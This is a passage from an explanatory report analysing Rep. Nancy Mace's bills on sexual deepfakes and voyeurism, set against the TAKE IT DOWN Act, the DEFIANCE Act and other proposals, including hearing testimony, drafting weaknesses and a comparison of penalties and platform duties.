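Szabo's example was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. A company traced the recording to the AI firm ElevenLabs, which suspended the customer's account. He told the hearing that the police had arrested the culprit under existing law, but his written statement, *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024), mentioned only investigations. New Hampshire charged a political consultant that May. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him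 in 2025. The case shows that investigators can trace a deepfake, but it is weaker evidence that existing criminal law is enough.

Timmons asked what law would apply if someone faked a video of Biden falling down. Szabo said it was complex and suggested a defamation suit. Timmons thought no law would apply.

Szabo had better evidence that enforcement was the weak point. Langworthy said that more than 99,000 American internet addresses had distributed known CSAM in a three-month period and that authorities had investigated only 782. A new offense will do little if police lack the time to investigate existing ones, and Szabo supported a bill to give them more resources.

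Waldman answered that people who want less regulation always say existing laws are enough. Those laws had already failed victims whose former partners published real intimate pictures, especially victims who had agreed to the original photograph, and states had to pass new laws. He wanted criminal penalties because nobody can reliably remove an image once it spreads. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had drawn more than 45 million views on X, and even she could not remove every copy. Most victims cannot afford a lawsuit, and many offenders could not pay damages. Mace agreed that damages were not enough. She wanted victims to be able to get every copy destroyed, on every device and anywhere online, but Waldman wrote in his testimony that complete removal was practically impossible.

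They also disagreed about how much of an obstacle the First Amendment was. Waldman compared sexual deepfakes to defamation, fraud and forgery, which the law has long punished and which harm people because others believe them. He cited the supreme courts of Minnesota and Illinois, which had upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. Those rulings only partly support his argument, because they concerned real images. Waldman also acknowledged that few states had laws specifically on deepfakes. In November, Connolly had raised the harder case of a caricature showing a politician as the emperor with no clothes. Waldman accepted that parody and satire have considerable protection.

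Szabo feared that courts would throw out a loosely written law and let offenders go free. He cited *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the 2002 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography because it covered images with no actual victim. His examples of careless definitions included an Iowa bill that defined AI so broadly that a campaign might have to put a disclaimer on an advertisement because software had cropped a photograph. The penalty for omitting the disclaimer was up to 90 days in jail.

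A later ruling supports his caution. In November, all four witnesses told Republican Tim Burchett that AI-generated sexual images of children should be illegal whether or not the child was real. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects the possession of such images when no real child appears in them, according to YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026). The judges urged the Supreme Court to change the law. Their reasoning does not cover sexual deepfakes of real, identifiable victims, which Waldman wanted to prohibit.

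But Szabo overstated one gap when he testified that federal law on CSAM required "an actual photo", and that offenders could therefore escape it by using AI to alter a picture of a child. As Waldman noted in *Addressing Real Harm Caused by Deepfakes* (2024), federal law already banned "morphed" images that put a real child's face on an adult's body. That ban covers sexually explicit conduct, however, so it may not cover fake pictures that are merely nude, like those Mani described. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. NetChoice was still calling on Congress afterwards to fill a "big gap" on altered images of children.

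Szabo and Waldman agreed on more than their opening statements suggested. Both wanted a new law on sexual deepfakes of real people, with room for parody, and Szabo told Timmons he agreed "hundred percent" that Congress should fill the gaps. They differed on what the law should punish. NetChoice's model bill covered people who share such images to coerce, harass or intimidate, and it exempted images clearly labeled as synthetic. Waldman wanted to prohibit intentional distribution without consent, whatever the motive.

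Waldman's version fits the evidence better. A boy who shares a fake nude picture of a classmate to amuse his friends may not intend to harass her, and Overton had warned in November against setting the standard of intent too high. Gregory's point that sexual deepfakes do harm even when nobody believes them also counts against the exemption for labeled deepfakes. A label would weaken Waldman's comparison with defamation, but he had also cited laws that punish harmful false images whether or not viewers believe them.

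### The federal voyeurism law

Mace wrongly told the March hearing that voyeurism was not a federal crime. Under Section 1801 of Title 18 of the US Code, it is a crime to intentionally capture an image of a person's private areas without consent, where that person can reasonably expect privacy, with a maximum sentence of a year in prison. The section is in chapter 88, which Mace said she had consulted for her deepfake bill.

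However, section 1801 applies only in the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States", which includes many military bases, some other federal land and American ships at sea. In her closing remarks, Mace acknowledged that voyeurism could break federal law "over international water". Her description was too narrow, because filming people with a hidden camera in a changing room on a military base could also be a federal crime.

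Her practical complaint was sound, since section 1801 does not cover a hidden camera in an ordinary house or holiday rental. Victims in those places depend on state law, and in South Carolina a first offense is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $500 and up to three years in prison. Mace said the law was unclear on whether filming a dozen women would still count as a first offense. A federal civil law lets victims sue over the disclosure of intimate images, but not over secret filming alone. Mace had also pointed out in November that it was written for real images rather than deepfakes.

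## Her bills against deepfakes and non-consensual intimate images

Mace introduced her main deepfake bill, the *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2024* (H.R. 7567), on March 6, 2024, six days before the hearing on sexual deepfakes. Three Republicans cosponsored it. In a press release, *Mace Introduces Bill Aimed to Combat the Growing Threat of Deepfake Pornography* (Office of Rep. Nancy Mace, 2024), she said it "addresses a gap in our legal framework". The House never voted on it. On April 1, 2025, she introduced the *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2025* (H.R. 2564), with no cosponsors. It would add a new crime to Title 18, directly after the federal voyeurism section.

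### What the main bill would punish

The bill would make it a crime to produce or distribute a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or to cause someone else to do so. A digital forgery is an intimate image that was made or altered with AI or other software and would look authentic to a reasonable person. Nudity alone makes an image intimate, so the bill would cover fake nudes that existing law on CSAM may miss. The person could be identifiable by a face, a birthmark or a name in the caption. Public figures get the same protection as everyone else.

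The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The bill applies only where the forgery has some link to interstate or foreign commerce, but using the internet would normally provide one. It also covers conduct abroad if the offender or the victim is American.

Prosecutors would have to prove "reckless disregard", which in criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The 2024 version covered anyone who acted "knowingly or recklessly". Dropping "knowingly" probably changes little, since courts generally accept proof of knowledge as proof of recklessness.

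The bill exempts people who distribute a forgery in good faith to the police, in a legal proceeding, for medical purposes, or to report or investigate unlawful content or unwelcome conduct. It also exempts communications services, including websites and apps, for content that other people provide, unless the service "recklessly distributes" it. The bill sets no deadline for removing content, but a platform that ignored clear warnings about a picture might lose its exemption.

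Companies that sell "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, would have a weaker defense. A prosecutor could argue that the app itself provides the picture and that the company therefore causes forgeries "to be produced". Mace opposed most new rules for AI developers, but her bill could expose some of them to prosecution.

### Weak points in the drafting

The bill punishes anyone who "acts with reckless disregard to produce or distribute" a forgery, but it doesn't specify what the person must disregard. It could be the victim's lack of consent, the chance that the image looks real, or the harm. For example, a man might forward a deepfake that he believes is ordinary commercial pornography. If the recklessness concerns consent, his guilt depends on whether he ignored warning signs, but if it concerns only the act of sending, he might be guilty regardless.

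Mace had already cosponsored a bill with clearer wording. The *Stopping Harmful Image Exploitation and Limiting Distribution Act*, a bipartisan bill from December 2024, would punish knowing distribution "with reckless disregard for the individual's lack of consent". The best defense of her own text is that courts usually apply a stated mental state to the facts that make an act wrongful, and the main such fact here is the lack of consent. A judge would probably read the clause that way, but a few more words would have made it explicit.

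The bill's listed exceptions cover only distribution. A forensic expert could give a court a forgery, but could not make one to show a jury how the defendant did it. Researchers who need test images for a deepfake detector would have the same problem. The gap is small, because researchers can use consenting volunteers or computer-generated faces of people who don't exist, and there are few other good reasons to make a realistic nude of someone who has not agreed to it.

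The lack of an express exception for matters of public concern is more serious. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service reported that the highest courts of six states had upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, with features such as a requirement of knowledge or specific intent and an exception for matters of public concern. Mace's bill has neither. A newspaper that printed a realistic fake of a candidate to expose a smear campaign would have to rely on the exception for reporting "unlawful content", which may not cover publication to the general public.

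In Mace's favor, the authenticity test excludes cartoons and obvious satire, and the newspaper could blur the picture. A court could also protect the newspaper under the First Amendment and leave the rest of the law in force, which the bill's severability clause is meant to allow. But Mace's VANISH Act of May 2024 included an exception for matters of public concern, and she could have copied it into the 2025 bill.

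The authenticity test may also create a loophole. If a forgery carries the word "fake", the defendant could argue that no reasonable person would take it for a real photograph. Sexual deepfakes can humiliate people even when nobody believes them, a point raised at the November 2023 hearing. Under two rival bills, by the Democrats Joe Morelle and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, a label or disclaimer does not excuse the offender.

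The hardest constitutional question is whether the law can punish people who make a forgery and never show it to anyone. The state rulings were about sharing images, so they offer little support for a law against making them. Mace can answer that nobody can reliably remove an image once it spreads, so the law has to apply before then. That is a good reason to cover production, but five years in prison is a heavy maximum for a picture that nobody else has seen.

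### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress instead passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill by Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The law covers both real intimate images and digital forgeries, but it punishes only people who knowingly publish them or threaten to do so.

For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the victim did not consent to publication, that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that what it shows is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the victim is under 18, the maximum is three years, but the publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

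The law also requires platforms that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Mace's main bill does not include these requirements.

The House passed the bill 409 to 2 on April 28, 2025. Caldwell (2025) reported in *House OKs Anti-'Revenge Porn' Bill Backed by Melania Trump* that only Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who called it "ripe for abuse", and Eric Burlison of Missouri voted no. Mace was not one of them, and her post that evening, which The Western Journal reproduced, suggests that she voted for the bill: "For every victim who felt powerless and alone, this is for you."

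Free-speech groups objected mainly to the removal duty. Law scholar Jess Miers called the Act a "weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025). Deseret News reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and others feared the short deadline would push platforms to use automated filters and remove lawful news reports, protest images and LGBTQ content.

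The law's incentives support this criticism. A platform risks a penalty from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if it leaves an unlawful image online, but it isn't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to challenge the removal and sets no specific penalty for a false request. The exception for matters of public concern appears in the criminal part of the Act but not in the removal part, so a platform might have to remove a newsworthy image that was legal to publish.

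Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, published in the Congressional Record as *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), so its supporters never answered this point directly. They argued that the existing system had failed. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, said platforms had promised to deal with such images, but victims still had great difficulty getting them removed and sometimes saw them resurface years later. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said 15 percent of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes of children at their schools in the 2023–24 school year.

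Supporters can also point out that the law covers only intimate images, and that the person in the picture or an authorized representative must sign a removal request and include contact details and a statement of good faith. These rules should deter some false complaints. But Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and still let users appeal afterwards, so the need for speed is only a partial answer to the critics.

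The criminal part took effect immediately. The removal duty has applied since May 19, 2026, and the FTC enforces it. It is too early to know how many lawful images platforms will remove. Courts may have to decide whether the duty covers deepfakes, because the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service thought the Act's definitions could support a reading of that phrase that includes digital forgeries.

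### How the two texts would apply at a school

If a 16-year-old boy uses an online app to turn a photograph of a classmate, also 16, into a realistic nude and keeps it on his phone, Mace's bill would cover this because he produced a forgery without the girl's consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not, because he has neither published the picture nor threatened to.

In the House debate, Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, described a teacher in his district who had used AI to make explicit images of his students from yearbook photographs. Bilirakis said the TAKE IT DOWN Act would have made all of the teacher's actions criminal. But the act would not apply if the teacher never published the images or threatened to, while Mace's bill would punish him for making them.

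Next, the boy sends the picture to four friends in a private chat. Mace's bill clearly covers this as distribution, whatever his motive. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the result depends on the meaning of "publish," which the law does not define. The Congressional Research Service warned that a court could decide that sending an image to one person in a direct message is not publishing, although at least one federal court had read the word more broadly in another context. A chat with four people falls somewhere between a direct message to one person and a public post.

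Prosecutors would also have to prove that the boy meant to humiliate the girl or to arouse someone. He might claim that he only wanted to amuse his friends, though a court could infer his intent from the picture. If the girl were 18, proof that the publication harmed her would be enough. In this respect, the law makes it harder to prosecute someone for publishing a forgery of a child than for publishing one of an adult.

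If a friend then posts the picture on a social media site, the TAKE IT DOWN Act lets the girl or her parents demand that the site remove it within 48 hours, a right that Mace's bill does not give them. But the removal requirement applies to platforms, so it would not remove copies from the other boys' phones.

The maximum sentences in both texts apply to adults. A 16-year-old would normally come under juvenile law, where a judge finds a child delinquent instead of convicting him of a crime, and federal prosecutors usually leave such cases to the states. In a case like Westfield, the duty to remove images would probably help more than the threat of a federal prison sentence.

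### Her related bills

Mace's voyeurism bills deal with secret filming, not deepfakes. She announced one in March 2024 and told Fox News that laws such as South Carolina's were inadequate and that the federal government should take a more active role. The current version, the *Stop VOYEURS Act of 2025*, would extend the federal voyeurism crime beyond federal territory and raise the maximum sentence from one year to five. It would apply whenever the offender used equipment that had crossed a state or national border, as almost any camera or phone has. A companion bill, the *Sue VOYEURS Act* (2025), would let victims sue.

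The *VANISH Act* (2024) would impose up to five years in prison for recklessly disclosing intimate images without consent, knowingly threatening to do so, or conspiring to do so. Mace aimed it at "revenge porn" and sextortion, in which offenders blackmail people with intimate images. Her office's press release, *Rep. Nancy Mace Introduces Legislation to Combat Non-consensual Disclosure of Intimate Image* (2024), cited more than 13,000 federal reports of online financial sextortion involving minors in 18 months, and at least 20 deaths. The act is more lenient toward platforms than her main bill. A service would lose its exemption only if it intentionally solicited unlawful images or knowingly and predominantly distributed them.

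Her civil bill, the *Increased Accountability for Nonconsensual Pornography Act of 2025*, would raise the damages for sharing an intimate image without consent from $150,000 to $500,000. The $150,000 is a fixed sum that a victim can claim instead of proving her losses, though Mace's office called it a "maximum civil penalty" in *Rep. Nancy Mace Reintroduces Bill to Crack Down on Nonconsensual Pornography* (2025). Mace gave a personal reason for the bill: "I'm not just a legislator on this issue—I'm a survivor."

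The press release also mentioned deepfakes, but the bill's text does not. Courts have not settled whether the existing right to sue covers deepfakes, and Mace's bill would not resolve the question.

In July 2025, Mace introduced the *RESPECT Act* (2025) to raise the maximum prison sentences in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had become law two months earlier. The maximum for publishing an intimate image would rise from two years to five if the victim is an adult and from three years to ten if the victim is a minor. The maximum for threatening to publish a deepfake would rise from 18 months to three years if the victim is an adult and from 30 months to five years if the victim is a minor.

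Mace said the RESPECT Act would make sure that abusers "don't just get a warning, they get prison time", according to her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Files Bill To Crack Down On Revenge Porn* (2025). But the TAKE IT DOWN Act already allows prison sentences, and the RESPECT Act sets no minimum, so a judge could still choose a fine. The bill would also widen the gap between the maximum sentences for threats involving real images and those involving deepfakes. If the victim is a minor, the maximum would be ten years for a real image and five for a deepfake.

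The *HONOR Act*, which Mace introduced in September 2025, would add digital forgeries to the military's existing ban on sharing intimate images, with punishment by court-martial. It borrows most of its wording from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, including the public-concern test, but it also covers anyone who "distributes" an image to another person, so it would clearly apply to a private message. On both points it is better drafted than Mace's main bill or the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it applies only to people under military law.

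### How the main proposals compare

Morelle spoke at Mace's March 2024 hearing in support of his own bill, which then had 52 cosponsors, according to his office's *Morelle pushes to make nonconsensual, AI-generated deepfakes a federal crime* (2024). He reintroduced the *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (2025) the next year. It creates both a crime and a right to sue. Unlike Mace's bill, it specifies that the recklessness must concern whether the disclosure will cause harm. But it also covers people who disclose a deepfake merely to "annoy" someone, which could invite a First Amendment challenge.

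Mace cosponsored Ocasio-Cortez's civil bill in 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB7569*. The Senate passed its own version, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, on January 13, 2026. It would let victims sue people who make forgeries as well as people who share them. If the maker did not intend to share the forgery, the victim would have to show that the maker knew of or recklessly disregarded actual or likely harm to her. Courts could order a defendant to delete or destroy the images, so this bill comes closer than Mace's main bill to her stated goal of destroying every copy.

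| Measure | Conduct | Penalty or remedy | Duties on platforms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mace's main bill, H.R. 2564 | Making or distributing a digital forgery | Up to 5 years in prison | No removal duty; liable for reckless distribution | In House Judiciary Committee as of June 2026 |
| RESPECT Act (Mace) | Same as the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Up to 5 years, or 10 if the victim is a minor; lower for deepfake threats | Adds none | Sent to two House committees in July 2025 |
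| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing real or fake images, or threatening to | Up to 2 years, or 3 if the victim is a minor; lower for deepfake threats | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Law since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| Morelle's bill, H.R. 1941 | Disclosing a deepfake, or threatening to | Up to 2 years, or 10 if it could affect government proceedings or facilitate violence; lawsuits for $150,000 or actual losses | None | In House Judiciary Committee as of June 2026 |
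| Ocasio-Cortez's civil bill (Senate version) | Making, sharing or soliciting a forgery, or possessing one with intent to share | Lawsuits for $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to assault, stalking or harassment, or for actual losses; deletion orders | None | Senate passed it in January 2026 |

### Where Mace's bills stand

All of Mace's 2024 bills on intimate images died in committee when that Congress ended in January 2025. They included her main bill, the VANISH Act and the first versions of her voyeurism and civil bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act later covered much of what the VANISH Act had proposed.

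The current bills had made no more progress by mid-2026. Her main bill had been with the House Judiciary Committee since April 1, 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2025*. The same committee had held the Stop VOYEURS Act since February 11, 2025, according to PolicySoup's *Stop VOYEURS Act of 2025*, and the civil bill since March 26, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Increased Accountability for Nonconsensual Pornography Act of 2025*. The last known action on the Sue VOYEURS Act is its referral to the Judiciary Committee in February 2025, and the last on the RESPECT Act is its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees that July.

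The HONOR Act had better prospects because it went to the Armed Services Committee, where Mace has a seat. In June 2026, that committee added 29 of her amendments to the annual defense bill, but her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Secures 29 Wins For America's Military* (2026) does not list the HONOR Act among them. The act was still in committee that month, according to PolicySoup's *HONOR Act*.

Any of these bills that has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The same is true of the DEFIANCE Act, even though the Senate has passed it. Mace will no longer be in the House, so another member would have to reintroduce her bills under new numbers.
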